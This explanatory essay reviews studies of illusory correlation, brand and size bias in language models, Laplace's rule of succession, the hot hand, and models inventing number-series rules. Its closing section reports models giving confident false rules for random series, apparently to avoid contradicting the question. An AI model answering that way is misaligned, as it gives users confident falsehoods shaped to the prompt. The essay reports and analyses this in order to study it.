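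The third version shows that models can use proportions when length is little help. They favoured the group with the higher share of good statements in seven of the eight cases, and the preference was significant in six of those. Llama-8B chose the better animal community 80 percent of the time but showed no such preference for the better company.

None of the experiments combines a large difference in length with a large difference in quality. They don't show whether a model would still choose a group with 26 statements, 54 percent of them good, over one with 13 statements, 69 percent of them good. It is therefore hard to say how much worse a group could be before a longer list stopped helping it.

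### The reasons models gave

Mai and colleagues also sorted the explanations from three of the open models (the DeepSeek model, Llama-8B and Gemma) by the kind of reasoning. In the forest task, 48 percent of Llama's explanations and 42 percent of Gemma's relied on a general impression of the group's tone, without any systematic count. Another 28 percent of Llama's and 35 percent of Gemma's sorted the groups into community-minded and individualistic ones. The DeepSeek model more often began by setting criteria for a good teammate, such as adaptability or teamwork, and did so in 24 percent of its explanations.

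On the company task, 45 percent of Llama's explanations listed positive points about a company and treated their number as a sign of quality. In the DeepSeek model's case, 22 percent of explanations read like a professional analyst's, and 21 percent of Gemma's cited consistently good news. Mai and colleagues quote one explanation that most statements about Company B are positive. This is equally true of Company A, so it is no reason to prefer either company.

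Adding up positive points would produce the preference for longer lists that the choices show. Group A has 18 good deeds and eight bad ones, while the smaller group has nine and four. Group A therefore wins if a reader counts only the good deeds, and it still wins, by ten to five, if the reader subtracts the bad deeds from the good ones. The groups tie only if the reader compares the proportions of good and bad deeds, which are the same in both.

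The explanations about community spirit indicate that at least some of the models' reasoning concerned what the animals did, not how many statements there were. In one quoted example, protesting against unfair rules counts as "self-focused rather than community-oriented". In the forest statements, the animal that protests against an unfair rule is Marko the bear, from Group B.

These explanations are weak evidence about what caused the choices. A model can write a plausible justification that had little to do with its answer. The models may also have cited a general impression so often because the instructions asked for one. Mai and colleagues counted explanations from every round, including the first, when the models had not yet seen any statements. An explanation such as "Maybe Group A is known for being very social" sounds like a guess from that round.

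### Do models favour large organisations?

Mai and colleagues call the two companies "larger" and "smaller", but these labels refer only to how many statements the reader sees about each one. The prompt never gives the size of either company, yet they summarise the result as a tendency to associate positive attributes with "large organizations".

A few statements suggest that a company is large, but they occur for both companies. Company B is bringing home $3.7 billion in foreign earnings and has more than 600 centres. Company A has "impressive economies of scale" and benefits from worldwide technology upgrades. A reader might also guess that a company with 24 press quotations is bigger than one with 12, because journalists write more about big companies. Mai and colleagues did not ask people or models which company was bigger, so there is no evidence that either made this inference.

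A preference for the longer list depends on the text in the prompt. Whether models favour large or famous companies, such as Apple or Tesla, is a separate question, because that preference would come from what a model learned in training. Several studies have examined this preference for well-known companies.

### Real companies and famous brands

One approach is to ask models for open-ended advice and count the names they recommend. Zhi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Exposing Product Bias in LLM Investment Recommendation*, asked seven models for investment suggestions under many combinations of budget, risk tolerance and market conditions. Ranked by the amount of money recommended, Microsoft was among the top three stocks for every model, and Apple was among the top two for six. Qwen-Plus recommended putting almost 32 percent of all the money into Apple.

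Zhi and colleagues measured the concentration with the Gini index, which is 0 if every product gets the same amount and approaches 1 if a few products get nearly everything. For stocks, it averaged 0.95. The index doesn't measure how much of this concentration was unjustified, because it compares the advice with an even spread, which is a strange standard for investment advice. A fund that tracks the market also puts far more money into Apple and Microsoft, which are among the most valuable companies in the world, than into a small firm.

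Research on consumer brands faces a similar difficulty. *Global is Good, Local is Bad?* (Kamruzzaman, Nguyen and Kim, 2024) found that models associate global brands with positive attributes more than they do local ones. For *Auditing Preferences for Brands and Cultures in LLMs* (2026), Rienecker, Mpofu and colleagues asked three models 2,070 questions in March 2025. The questions were written for nine types of customer, such as budget-conscious or environmentally minded ones. Tesla was among the first five recommendations in about 90 percent of the answers about electric cars, and Samsung in at least 91 percent of those about smartphones.

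Rienecker and colleagues then compared the recommendations with market data. The Chinese company BYD sells more electric cars than any other company, but Tesla was every model's top recommendation. The ten best-selling running-shoe brands include four American, three European and three Asian ones, but the models mostly recommended American brands. So size alone does not explain the recommendations. The questions were all in English, and American brands may be more prominent in English-language text.

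#### Two audits that seem to disagree

Two studies of newer models reached opposite conclusions about popular brands. Monaco, Lenti and Pierri (2026), in *The Popular Get More Popular*, collected 19,200 answers about sport, fashion and beauty, insurance and travel in Italy from GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and the search engine Perplexity. They ranked brands by how often people searched for them on Google. When the models could search the web, they mentioned the most popular fifth of brands 1.4 to 2.8 times as often as the average brand. The effect was small in absolute terms, since a brand with ten times as many Google searches as another appeared in roughly one more answer out of 100.

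In *Evaluating Brand Retrieval and Ranking in Large Language Model Recommendations*, Malthouse, Lee and colleagues (2026) saw little sign of a bias towards popular brands. They asked six models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, to name up to five brands of cordless drill, hiking jacket, coffee maker, cat food or boat cruise. Many established brands, including L.L.Bean, Craftsman, Braun and Philips, never appeared. Disney Cruise Line, one of the best-known cruise brands in their data, almost never appeared, while the less prominent Viking did well. For drills and jackets, the models tended to favour expensive brands over mass-market ones.

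Much of the disagreement arises because the studies define "popular" differently. Malthouse and colleagues used a commercial measure of how readily a brand comes to consumers' minds. When they compared the recommendations with other data, they found that Google searches, the measure Monaco and colleagues had used, best predicted a brand's prominence. Advertising spending added almost nothing to the prediction once they accounted for the other measures.

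The two studies also selected brands differently. Monaco and colleagues included a brand only if at least one model had mentioned it five times, so a well-known brand that the models never mentioned could not count against their conclusion. Malthouse and colleagues drew up most of their list from market data, which is how they noticed the omissions. Together, the results suggest that models favour brands that people look up online but do not always recommend household names.

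#### Changing only the name

Better-known products may also be better, so counting recommendations cannot show whether a model favors them for their names or their quality. Experiments can isolate the effect of the name by changing it and keeping everything else the same. In *Incumbent Advantage*, Chu and Hou (2026) gave three models a choice of ten skincare products with identical ratings, prices and descriptions. One had a real brand name, such as CeraVe, and nine had invented names. If the name didn't matter, the models would have chosen the real brand about one time in ten, but they chose it in all 670 trials.

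The preference was easy to overturn. Chu and Hou estimated that, in direct comparisons, the models would choose the invented brand half the time if its customer rating was 0.075 stars higher or its price was about 7 percent lower. When the real brand was clearly worse, the models chose it in less than 5 percent of cases. Familiarity therefore mattered mostly when the brands were otherwise nearly equal. Claude favored the real brand more strongly than the other two models did, and switched to the invented one in only 22 percent of trials at the smallest rating difference tested.

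As in the forest task, the options in this design are equally good and the model has to pick one. In both tasks, a strong preference between equal options is little evidence of how the model would choose if one were better.

The ten products also don't show whether models favor famous brands or avoid unknown ones. Chu and Hou argue that models favor famous brands, because Anker, a cable maker, was harder to beat than Duracell, a battery brand. They attribute this difference to the models' knowledge of the brands, but the two brands are in different product categories.

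Monaco and colleagues tested the question more directly by having four models rank five product pages and changing only the names on one of them. The page ranked 0.44 places higher with its real brand and product names than with invented ones. It also ranked higher with another company's name than with an invented brand. The difference between a famous name and a less familiar one was only 0.05 places and not statistically significant. This suggests that models rank products lower when their names are unfamiliar, but that fame beyond basic familiarity adds little.

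#### Large and small companies on the stock market

*Your AI, Not Your View* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) is the closest test of whether company size affects models' choices. The researchers used 427 companies from the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, and had a separate model invent equally strong arguments for buying and selling each stock. Six models then decided ten times per stock whether to buy or sell. Lee and colleagues report that most models preferred the larger companies.

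The score is the absolute difference between the number of "buy" and "sell" decisions, divided by ten, so a model scores 1 whether it decides to buy all ten times or to sell all ten times. DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.86 on average for the most valuable quarter of the companies and 0.67 for the least valuable. Its decisions about the larger companies were therefore more one-sided, which could reflect firmer opinions about companies that appear more often in its training data, but the scores don't show that it favored buying them. Three other models had significant gaps between size groups, while GPT-4.1 and Mistral did not. Every company in the index is large, so the experiment provides little evidence about small firms.

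Lee and colleagues also tested how models respond when most of the arguments go against their existing preference. They took stocks from the groups on which a model had the strongest preferences and gave it more arguments against its earlier decision than for it, for example three against two. Each argument predicted a price change of 5 percent, so the side with more arguments had the stronger case. When a model saw only opposing arguments, it almost always changed its decision. When it saw arguments on both sides, it changed its decision much less often, and Llama-4-Scout and DeepSeek-V3 were especially unlikely to change theirs when the numbers were close. In the forest, where the models knew nothing about either group beforehand, Llama-4-Scout had chosen the side with more statements 83 percent of the time.

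## Whether favouring the better-documented group is a mistake

In the forest task, all nine models favoured the group with more statements, and Mai and colleagues count this as an illusion. Their argument has three premises, none of which holds in general. The first is that the evidence for both groups is equal because both have the same share of good deeds. The second is that a reader without the illusion would therefore pick each group about half the time. The third is that any shift from an even split towards the larger group measures how strongly the reader associates that group with good behaviour.

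### Do equal shares amount to equal evidence?

Both lists have the same share of good deeds, but the reader has to pick a creature whose future behaviour is on neither list. The reader must therefore guess how each group as a whole behaves from 26 examples of one and 13 of the other, and the number of examples affects what the reader can conclude.

Costello and Watts give an extreme example. Suppose that a sample of two items and a sample of 20 items both contain no instance of some feature. If a quarter of the population had the feature, a sample of two would miss it 56 percent of the time, and a sample of 20 only 0.3 percent of the time, so the larger sample is much better evidence that the feature is rare.

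Costello's argument uses the rule of succession, a formula by the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. If K of N observed cases have a feature, the probability that the next case has it is

(K + 1) / (N + 2)

This is the share the reader would get after adding two imaginary cases to the sample, one with the feature and one without. For the forest groups, the rule gives

- Group A: (18 + 1) / (26 + 2) = 19/28 ≈ 0.679
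- Group B: (9 + 1) / (13 + 2) = 10/15 ≈ 0.667

Both results are below the observed share of 0.692 because the imaginary cases move the estimate towards one half. The effect is larger for the shorter list, where the two extra cases make up more of the total. Group A is therefore the slightly better bet. The same calculation gives 0.654 for the company with more statements and 0.643 for the other.

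The advantage is tiny. Under the same assumptions, the probability that Group A has the higher rate of good deeds is only about 52 percent. The longer list matters more for judging whether most of a group's deeds are good. A reader can be 97 percent sure of this for Group A and 91 percent sure for Group B. A larger volume of evidence is therefore stronger evidence on this question, although Mai and colleagues criticise the models for a tendency to "treat evidence volume as evidence strength".

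### What the calculation assumes

The rule of succession assumes that, before reading anything, the reader considers every rate of good deeds from 0 to 100 percent equally likely. Statisticians call this a uniform prior. Costello argues that this prior suits invented groups about which the reader knows nothing.

He supports the rule with a simulation that picked a rate at random, drew a sample from a population with that rate, and repeated this 10,000 times. It then averaged the rates that had produced samples of the same composition. When three quarters of a sample had the feature, the population rate averaged 0.72 for samples of 16, 0.70 for samples of eight and 0.67 for samples of four.

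*Normative accounts of illusory correlations* (Bott, Kellen and Klauer, 2021) is the main reply to Costello. A draft of it appears in Bott's doctoral thesis, *New Insights Into Cognitive Processes in Pseudocontingency Inference* (2020). The draft points out that the simulation has to agree with the rule because it draws its rates from a uniform prior. The simulation therefore shows what follows from assuming that prior, but not whether the assumption is right.

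Bott also gives a more general formula that allows for other expectations:

(w × m + K) / (w + N)

Here m is the rate the reader expected beforehand, and w is the weight of that expectation, measured in imaginary cases. The rule of succession is the version with m = 0.5 and w = 2. The table shows how the estimates for the forest groups change with the reader's expectations.

| Expectation before reading | Group A | Group B |
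|---|---|---|
| Every rate is equally likely (m = 0.5, w = 2) | 0.679 | 0.667 |
| The rate is probably near one half (m = 0.5, w = 20) | 0.609 | 0.576 |
| Most deeds are good (m = 0.8, w = 2) | 0.700 | 0.707 |
| The groups have the same rate, and every rate is equally likely | 0.683 | 0.683 |

Which group a reader should prefer depends on whether they expected a rate of good behaviour below or above the observed 69 percent. Someone who expects animals in a story to behave well 80 percent of the time should slightly prefer Group B, since there is less evidence that its members fall short of this. A reader who takes A and B to be arbitrary labels should combine the two lists and prefer neither. Costello's calculation therefore shows that a reader can prefer one of the groups without making a mistake about the statements, but it does not prove that Group A is the right choice.

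These estimates all also assume that the statements are a fair sample of each group's behaviour. Costello reports that Hamilton and Gifford told their students the sample was fair. The forest prompt says only that the information is "intentionally limited", and the company prompt says that the quotes come from various financial periodicals.

Another of Bott's objections concerns how to turn a range of possible rates into one estimate. The rule of succession averages the possible rates, weighted by how probable the reader considers each one. The reader could instead report the most probable rate. With a uniform prior, this is the observed share, which is 69 percent for both groups, so the difference disappears. Which estimate is better depends on how serious different errors are.

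This matters when an experimenter asks for an estimate, but less when the reader has to choose a teammate. The choice depends on how likely the next creature is to behave well, and that probability is the weighted average however errors are penalised. Laplace derived his rule for this kind of prediction about the next case.

### Is this how people reason?

Even if a preference for the larger group can be rational, people may have it for other reasons. Hamilton and Gifford's students answered as if 66 percent of the larger group's deeds were good, against 56 percent of the smaller group's. That ten-point gap is about eight times as large as the one the rule gives.

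A different prior does little to close that difference. If the reader expects a rate of one half, the general formula gives a gap of at most 3.3 points, however strong the expectation. To justify a gap of ten points, the reader would have to start out believing that only about 11 percent of deeds are good. The rule also may not apply to these answers. Costello says that it covers conclusions about a population, not questions about the sample itself. Hamilton and Gifford asked about the sample, specifically how many of each group's acts had been undesirable.

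Costello explains the larger gap by adding random forgetting to the rule, which makes both samples smaller. Even if people forget 80 percent of the statements, his model gives 64 and 60 percent, a much smaller gap than the students'.

The rule of succession can pull an estimate towards one half, but never past it. Bott and her co-authors compared the rule with results from 49 experimental conditions, and in 27 of them people estimated that the more common outcome made up less than half of the smaller group's cases. In Hamilton and Gifford's second experiment, for example, two thirds of the acts in each group were bad, but students put the share of bad acts at 66 percent for the larger group and 45 percent for the smaller one.

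Their alternative model uses only the totals, as in a pseudocontingency. Suppose a reader of the forest statements remembers that 26 were about Group A and 13 about Group B, and that 27 deeds were good and 12 bad, but not who did what. Group B could then have done anywhere from 0 to 12 of the bad deeds, which gives 13 possibilities. Group A has the better record in eight of them, Group B in four, and they tie in one. If all 13 are equally likely, the expected share of good deeds is 77 percent for Group A and 54 percent for Group B.

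So it is not illogical for someone who has only the totals to link the more common group with the more common kind of statement. Bott defends this inference as a sensible way for people with limited memory to use the information they retain. That defence is weaker for a language model, which can still read all 39 statements when it answers.

### Must an unbiased reader split evenly?

Mai and colleagues write that a neutral choice in these tasks "should be close to random selection". But a reader who works out the probabilities of 0.679 and 0.667 and always picks the better option will choose Group A 100 times out of 100. The minority-choice rate is then zero, and the score for the illusion is 0.5, the highest possible. A reader who wrongly believes that the rates are 90 and 40 percent will get the same score.

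The score therefore shows how consistently a reader prefers one group, but not how different the reader thinks the groups are. This is also true of readers who are less than perfectly consistent. In a common model of such choices, the probability of choosing Group A is

P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s × d))

where d is the difference the reader perceives between the two rates and s is the reader's sensitivity to differences. GPT-4o chose Group A in 95 percent of its answers, which requires s × d to be about 2.9. That could mean a perceived difference of 0.012, as under the rule of succession, with a sensitivity of about 250. It could equally mean a difference of 0.10, as among Hamilton and Gifford's students, with a sensitivity of about 29. The choice rate alone can't distinguish between the two.

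A reader who sees no difference between the groups doesn't have to choose each group equally often, because always taking the first option, or the one with more information, is a reasonable way to break a tie. Swapping the labels and the order would balance out a habit of taking the first option, but a habit of taking the better-documented one would still affect the results.

An even split doesn't rule out an illusion either. If half the people were convinced that Group A was better and the other half that Group B was, the minority-choice rate would be 0.50.

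### Caution about small samples

A reader may also favour Group A because Group B is harder to judge. With a uniform prior, the possible rates spread around the expected one with a standard deviation of 0.087 for Group A and 0.118 for Group B. A cautious reader might compare the groups by how bad each could plausibly be. The rate one standard deviation below the expected one is 0.59 for Group A and 0.55 for Group B, a gap of about four percentage points, compared with about one between the expected rates.

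A cautious reader can even prefer Group A when its expected share of good deeds is slightly lower. The reader who expected 80 percent of deeds to be good estimated a share of 0.707 for Group B and 0.700 for Group A. One standard deviation below those estimates, the figures are 0.59 for Group B and 0.61 for Group A. This reader could choose Group A while believing that Group B is probably a little better, so the choice would not be evidence of an illusory association.

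Whether such caution is sensible depends on what is at stake. If all that matters is whether the new teammate's next deed is good, the reader needs only the expected rate, however uncertain it is. Caution makes more sense if the teammate will stay long and a bad one would do more harm than a good one would do good. Investors often accept a lower expected return in exchange for less risk. The forest prompt doesn't specify what the teammate will do or what harm a bad choice would cause.

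#### The control with a slightly worse majority

Mai and colleagues could reply that models favoured the group with the longer list even when its share of good deeds was lower. In that version of the forest task, Group A had 16 good and eight bad deeds, while Group B had nine good and four bad. The rule of succession puts the probability that the next deed is good at 17/26 (0.654) for Group A and 10/15 (0.667) for Group B. A reader who followed the rule should choose Group B, but all four models tested favoured Group A, so the rule with a uniform prior can't explain their choices.

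A cautious estimate can put the better-documented group ahead. One standard deviation below the expected rates, Group A is at about 0.56 and Group B at about 0.55, so Group A is ahead again. The order reverses at roughly half a standard deviation, so the caution required is not extreme. The result is similar in the company version, where the expected rates are 0.625 for the longer list and 0.643 for the shorter one, but one standard deviation lower they are 0.53 and 0.52.

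Even someone who isn't cautious would favour Group A if they expected more strongly that the rate is near one half. That expectation would have to count as more than 5.3 imaginary cases in the forest task, or more than eight in the company task, instead of two.

Mai and colleagues describe the smaller group in this control, Group B, as having a "genuinely higher positive rate". Its rate is higher in the statements, but the statements are weak evidence about the groups themselves. With a uniform prior, the probability that Group B has the higher underlying rate is about 54 percent, so a reader who picks Group A is only slightly less likely to be right than one who picks Group B.

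However, this defence could excuse almost any preference for a slightly worse group with a longer list, and there is little sign that the models were being cautious in this way. None of the sample explanations that Mai and colleagues print mentions that a short list makes a group harder to judge. The closest is "Company A is better because it has more statements", which they classify as an error. It is wrong about the printed prompt, where Company B has more statements, but a cautious investor could reasonably prefer the company with more.

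### Tests that would separate the explanations

The most direct test is to ask for the rates. The question "What percentage of the statements about Group B describe good deeds?" has a correct answer, which is 69 percent for both groups. The question "How likely is another member of Group B to do something good?" can reasonably have somewhat different answers for the two groups. A model that answered the first question correctly and still chose Group A would prefer Group A without holding a false belief about the statements. A ten-point gap between the groups on the second question would be much harder to defend than merely choosing Group A.

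An experiment by Bott and Thorsten Meiser, summarised in Bott's thesis, shows why it helps to collect both choices and estimates. Participants watched two shares gain or lose and then traded them. At one time of day, the first share had 15 gains and nine losses (63 percent gains), and the second had eight gains and two losses (80 percent). Participants chose the first share 61 percent of the time. They also estimated its chance of a gain at 55 percent, against 47 percent for the second, so they had the order wrong. The rule of succession favours the second share, even when each share's estimate is lowered by one standard deviation, so caution about the smaller sample does not justify preferring the first.

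#### Asking who did what

Another test is to describe a new deed and ask which group the person who did it probably belongs to. Group A accounts for 18 of the 27 good deeds and eight of the 12 bad ones, two thirds of each. A reader who sees no association should therefore give Group A the same probability for a good deed as for a bad one. If the probability is higher for good deeds, the reader associates Group A with good behaviour. A general liking for Group A or for the longer list would not necessarily produce this difference.

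The question should ask for a probability. A reader who always names the more likely group would answer "Group A" for every deed, good or bad, which would hide a small association.

#### Making bad deeds common

Mai and colleagues always used more good statements than bad ones. Reversing the numbers would give Group A 8 good and 18 bad statements, and Group B 4 good and 9 bad. The explanations that predict the same result in the original task would then predict different results.

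| How the reader chooses | Mostly good deeds | Mostly bad deeds |
|---|---|---|
| Counts only the good deeds | A | A |
| Subtracts the bad deeds from the good ones | A | B |
| Associates the frequent group with the frequent kind of deed | A | B |
| Uses the rule of succession | A | B |
| Is cautious by one standard deviation | A | A |
| Compares the observed shares | Tie | Tie |

When bad deeds outnumber good ones, a reader who counts good deeds still prefers Group A, which has eight to Group B's four. A reader who associates the larger group with the more common behaviour links Group A with bad behaviour and prefers Group B. The rule of succession also favours Group B, giving it a 0.333 probability of a good deed against 0.321 for Group A. One standard deviation below those estimates, Group A is ahead, by 0.23 to 0.22.

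People faced a similar choice in the share experiment. At the other time of day, when losses were more common, the first share had two gains and eight losses, and the second had nine gains and 15 losses. The second share had both more gains and a higher rate of gains. But someone who associated the less common share with the less common outcome would link the first share with gains and choose it. Participants chose the first share 60 percent of the time.

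This preference is less reliable than the preference for the frequent share when gains are common. In a later experiment, participants decided which time of day to observe. They chose the first share 67 percent of the time when gains were common, but only 51 percent of the time when losses were. Bott reports that other studies also found weaker effects, or none, when most outcomes were bad. If a model showed no preference in the reversed forest task, the result would therefore be hard to interpret without the model's estimates of the rates.

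A further version could test whether a model is being cautious or just counting good deeds, by making the larger group much worse. Suppose Group A had 14 good and 12 bad deeds, while Group B still had nine good and four bad. Group A would still have more good deeds, but its expected rate of good deeds would be 0.54, compared with 0.67 for Group B. One standard deviation lower, the rates would be 0.44 and 0.55. No reasonable degree of caution would put Group A ahead, so a model that still chose it for its behaviour would be making a mistake.

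## Finding order in random numbers and random outcomes

It is surprisingly hard to know what chance should look like, and both researchers and the people they test have got this wrong. This complicates the use of random sequences to test illusory pattern perception. Such sequences seem to offer a cleaner test than two lists of good and bad deeds, because if chance alone produced a series of coin tosses or numbers, there is no rule to find, and anyone who reports one seems to be mistaken.

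### Patterns in coin tosses

Ten tosses of a fair coin have 1,024 equally likely outcomes. In 476 of these, or 46 percent, the same side comes up at least four times in a row. A simulation in *What’s the probability of x consecutive results* gave nearly the same figure, 45.8 percent. Runs of five or more occur in 22 percent of cases. Most people expect a coin to switch sides more often than this, so a random sequence can look suspicious to them.

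Van Prooijen and colleagues used the website random.org to toss a virtual coin 100 times, with the condition that exactly half the tosses came up heads. They split the tosses into ten sets of ten. By chance, the first set was HTHHHHHHTH, which has six heads in a row and reads the same backwards. In their first experiment, 264 Americans rated each set, and then all 100 tosses together, from 1 ("completely random") to 7 ("completely determined").

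The average rating was 2.82, on the random side of the scale. People who gave higher ratings also tended to believe more in well-known conspiracy theories (r = 0.37), in an invented one about the energy drink Red Bull (r = 0.44) and in the supernatural (r = 0.38). The correlations were somewhat weaker (0.23 to 0.33) for the single rating of all 100 tosses, which depends less on the unusual first set.

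A rating above 1 is not obviously an error. Participants had to judge for themselves whether chance had produced the tosses, and HTHHHHHHTH gives some reason for doubt. The second experiment, with 223 people, partly removed this doubt by telling half of them that random.org had generated the sequences and that every toss had an independent 50 percent chance of being heads. Their average rating was still 3.32, on a scale from "totally random" to "totally showed a pattern". The other half were told to use their intuition to look for a pattern, and their average was 4.03. The question was ambiguous even for people who were told the tosses were random, because HHHTTTTTHH, another of the sequences, does show a pattern of sorts, whatever produced it.

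*Replication of Study 2 by van Prooijen et al* (Salim, 2025) repeated the second experiment with 227 people. The instructions had a slightly larger effect this time, with averages of 3.16 and 4.15. The correlations with beliefs shrank from 0.23 to 0.07 for well-known conspiracy theories, from 0.29 to 0.16 for the invented one and from 0.32 to 0.11 for the supernatural. Of the new correlations, only the one for the invented conspiracy theory was significant. The instruction to look for patterns did not directly change people's beliefs in either experiment.

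#### Pollock and Vasarely

Van Prooijen and colleagues' third experiment is evidence that the correlations are not just due to some people liking to pick high numbers on any scale. Its 214 participants saw either nine chaotic paintings by Jackson Pollock or nine geometric ones by Victor Vasarely, and rated how clearly they saw a pattern in each. The average rating was 2.74 for the Pollocks and 5.82 for the Vasarelys. Seeing patterns in the Pollocks was correlated with all three kinds of belief (r = 0.31 to 0.36). Seeing them in the Vasarelys was not correlated with belief in conspiracies, and people who saw them less clearly believed more in the supernatural (r = −0.31).

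Van Prooijen and colleagues conclude that only illusory patterns are associated with irrational beliefs. Careless responding could produce some of the same results. Someone who clicks at random will average about 4 on the pattern scale, which is high for a Pollock and low for a Vasarely, and about 3 out of 5 on supernatural belief, where the average was 2.12. A few such participants would create a correlation between seeing patterns and supernatural belief that is positive for Pollock and negative for Vasarely. They would also report being unusually familiar with the paintings, and familiarity ratings did correlate strongly with supernatural belief (r = 0.56). Careless responding explains less of the results for well-known conspiracy theories, because average belief in those was close to the middle of the scale.

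A study by Dieguez and colleagues found no link between conspiracy beliefs and judgements of randomness. Van Prooijen and colleagues point out that not all of the study's sequences were random, and that one had the same outcome 12 times in a row. A person who is good at judging randomness should find that sequence suspicious, so the scores combined correct detections with illusory ones. Most of the participants were also students, among whom such correlations may be weaker. Given these findings and Salim's, the link between seeing false patterns and holding irrational beliefs is probably real in some groups but smaller than the first experiment suggested.

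### The hot hand

Van Prooijen and colleagues mention basketball as an everyday example of the illusion. Players and fans believe in a "hot hand", the idea that a player who has just scored several times is more likely to score again. In 1985, the psychologists Thomas Gilovich, Robert Vallone and Amos Tversky tested this with 26 players from Cornell University's teams. Most took 100 shots from a distance at which they should score about half the time.

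On average, the players made 49 percent of their shots after three or more hits in a row and 45 percent after three or more misses, a difference that was not significant. Gilovich and colleagues called the belief in the hot hand a "powerful and widely shared cognitive illusion", and most researchers accepted this for three decades.

Gilovich and colleagues had assumed that a player without a hot hand would do equally well after hits and after misses. In *Surprised by the Hot Hand Fallacy?*, Miller and Sanjurjo (2018) proved that this assumption is wrong for the averages that Gilovich and colleagues calculated. Three tosses of a fair coin are enough to show the problem. Suppose someone writes down every toss that comes directly after a head, then calculates the share of those tosses that are heads.

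| Sequence | Tosses after a head | Share of heads |
|---|---|---|
| TTT | none | – |
| TTH | none | – |
| THT | T | 0 |
| HTT | T | 0 |
| HTH | T | 0 |
| THH | H | 1 |
| HHT | H, T | 1/2 |
| HHH | H, H | 1 |

The six sequences that have a share are equally likely, and their shares average 5/12, or 42 percent, although the coin is fair. Four of the eight tosses in the middle column are heads. The average falls below one half because it weights sequences equally instead of tosses, so the two heads counted in HHH together get no more weight than the one tail counted in THT.

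Gilovich and colleagues calculated the share of shots each player made after a streak, then averaged those shares across players. For players who take 100 shots and always have a 50 percent chance of scoring, Miller and Sanjurjo calculated that the share after three hits is on average 8 percentage points lower than the share after three misses. A difference of zero would therefore have been evidence for the hot hand. Among the 25 players who had both kinds of streak, the share was on average 3 points higher after three hits, and the difference rises to 13 points after a correction based on each player's own scoring rate. With the correction, 19 of the 25 shot better after hits. Miller and Sanjurjo also compared each player's record with random rearrangements of the same hits and misses, which avoids the bias, and got a similar result.

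The correction matters even more for short sequences. In a later experiment with 40 shots per player, players seemed to shoot 2 percentage points worse after hits. Miller and Sanjurjo put the bias at 20 percentage points, and correcting for it gives an advantage of 18 percentage points after hits.

#### Do fans still exaggerate?

Miller and Sanjurjo conclude that belief in the hot hand is not an illusion. Ritzwoller and Romano (2019), in *Uncertainty in the Hot Hand Fallacy*, are more cautious. They agree that shooting is not perfectly random for every player. But in the Cornell data they trace the evidence to one person, Shooter 109, who hit 16 shots in a row immediately after missing 15 out of 18. They also calculate that the four experiments they examined were too small to detect hot hands of a plausible size.

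Under Mai and colleagues' formula, believing in a hot hand is not an illusion if hot hands exist. The illusion would be believing that the effect is stronger than it is, and to detect that, researchers would have to measure both the belief and the effect. Ritzwoller and Romano argue that the existing estimates of people's beliefs are not comparable with the measurements of shooting. People do seem to know something about the real effect. In one experiment, semi-professional players ranked their teammates by how much each one's shooting improved after three hits, without having seen the shots, and their rankings agreed fairly well with the results (a correlation of 0.60 in the expected direction). This shows that the players could tell which teammates had hotter hands, but they could still have overestimated the effect for everyone.

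### Asking models for a rule

The philosopher Francis Bacon wrote in 1620 that the human mind tends to suppose more order in the world than it finds. *The Idola Tribus of AI* (Ishikawa, Todo and colleagues, 2025), which takes its name from Bacon, tested whether language models do the same with numbers. Of the 724 series in the test, some followed a simple rule, some followed one except for a single term that was off by 1, and some were random. Five models received the first five numbers of each series with the instruction "Please explain the regularity in the following number series in one sentence".

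An answer counted as a success if its rule fitted all five numbers. For every series without a clean rule, answering "random" also counted. In a second round, the models were also told that they could call a series random if they found no significant regularity. The table gives the average success rate of the five models.

| Type of series | Example | "The regularity" | "Random" allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
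| Same amount added | 8, 9, 10, 11, 12 | 100% | 100% |
| Same factor | 3, −6, 12, −24, 48 | 98.8% | 99.8% |
| Steadily growing steps | 4, 7, 11, 16, 22 | 85.4% | 88.4% |
| Same amount added, one term off | 8, 10, 10, 11, 12 | 41.7% | 53.8% |
| Same factor, one term off | 3, −6, 11, −24, 48 | 34.1% | 44.7% |
| Growing steps, one term off | 4, 8, 11, 16, 22 | 41.8% | 51.8% |
| Random but increasing | 17, 25, 33, 43, 50 | 35.4% | 56.4% |
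| Random | 54, 1, 78, 7, 49 | 26.8% | 78.0% |

The models were nearly perfect on the simplest rules but failed on almost three quarters of the random series. OpenAI's o3, which reasons at length before answering, did best on the random series, getting 52 percent right. Meta's Llama 3.3 gave a false rule for all 100 of them.

The false rules often fitted only the beginning of a series. For the series 2, 33, 9, 25, 51, GPT-4.1's rule was to alternate between adding 31 and subtracting 24. This works for the first three numbers, but the fourth would be 40 instead of 25. Other answers from o3 and o4-mini were based on atomic numbers, football players, tarot cards and telephone country codes.

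#### Obeying the question

A request to explain "the regularity" implies that there is one, and the dots at the end of each series suggest that it continues, so a cooperative reader will look for a rule. Van Prooijen and colleagues' participants also reported more of a pattern when instructed to look for one, although their ratings rose by less than a point on a seven-point scale.

For the models, being allowed to answer "random" made a very large difference. The next table splits the answers about the 100 random series into three kinds, using the success rates and the share of "random" answers that Ishikawa and colleagues report.

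| | Original: random | Original: fitting rule | Original: false rule | Allowed: random | Allowed: fitting rule | Allowed: false rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 5 | 3 | 92 | 83 | 0 | 17 |
| o3 | 28 | 24 | 48 | 87 | 7 | 6 |
| o4-mini | 14 | 29 | 57 | 93 | 4 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 17 | 14 | 69 | 30 | 0 | 70 |
| Llama 3.3 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 86 | 0 | 14 |

Llama's false rules fell from 100 to 14. If it had really perceived a rule in each series, one extra sentence should not have changed its answer so often. Much of the effect in the first round therefore seems to come from a tendency not to contradict the question. Gemini is the exception. Its success rate went from 31 to 30 percent, and it still gave 70 false rules when it had an easy way to avoid stating one. Of the five models, it is the best candidate for one that does see order in random numbers, or at least fails to check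 the order it suggests.

The false rules are bad answers even if the models were only obeying the prompt. Choosing between two equally good groups of animals is defensible, but "add 31, then subtract 24" contradicts the numbers in the prompt. A model could have written that it found no rule, as o3 did 28 times without being invited to. The user gets a confident falsehood either way, so the reason for it matters mainly for deciding how to fix it. If the wording of the question is the cause, a better question solves most of the problem.

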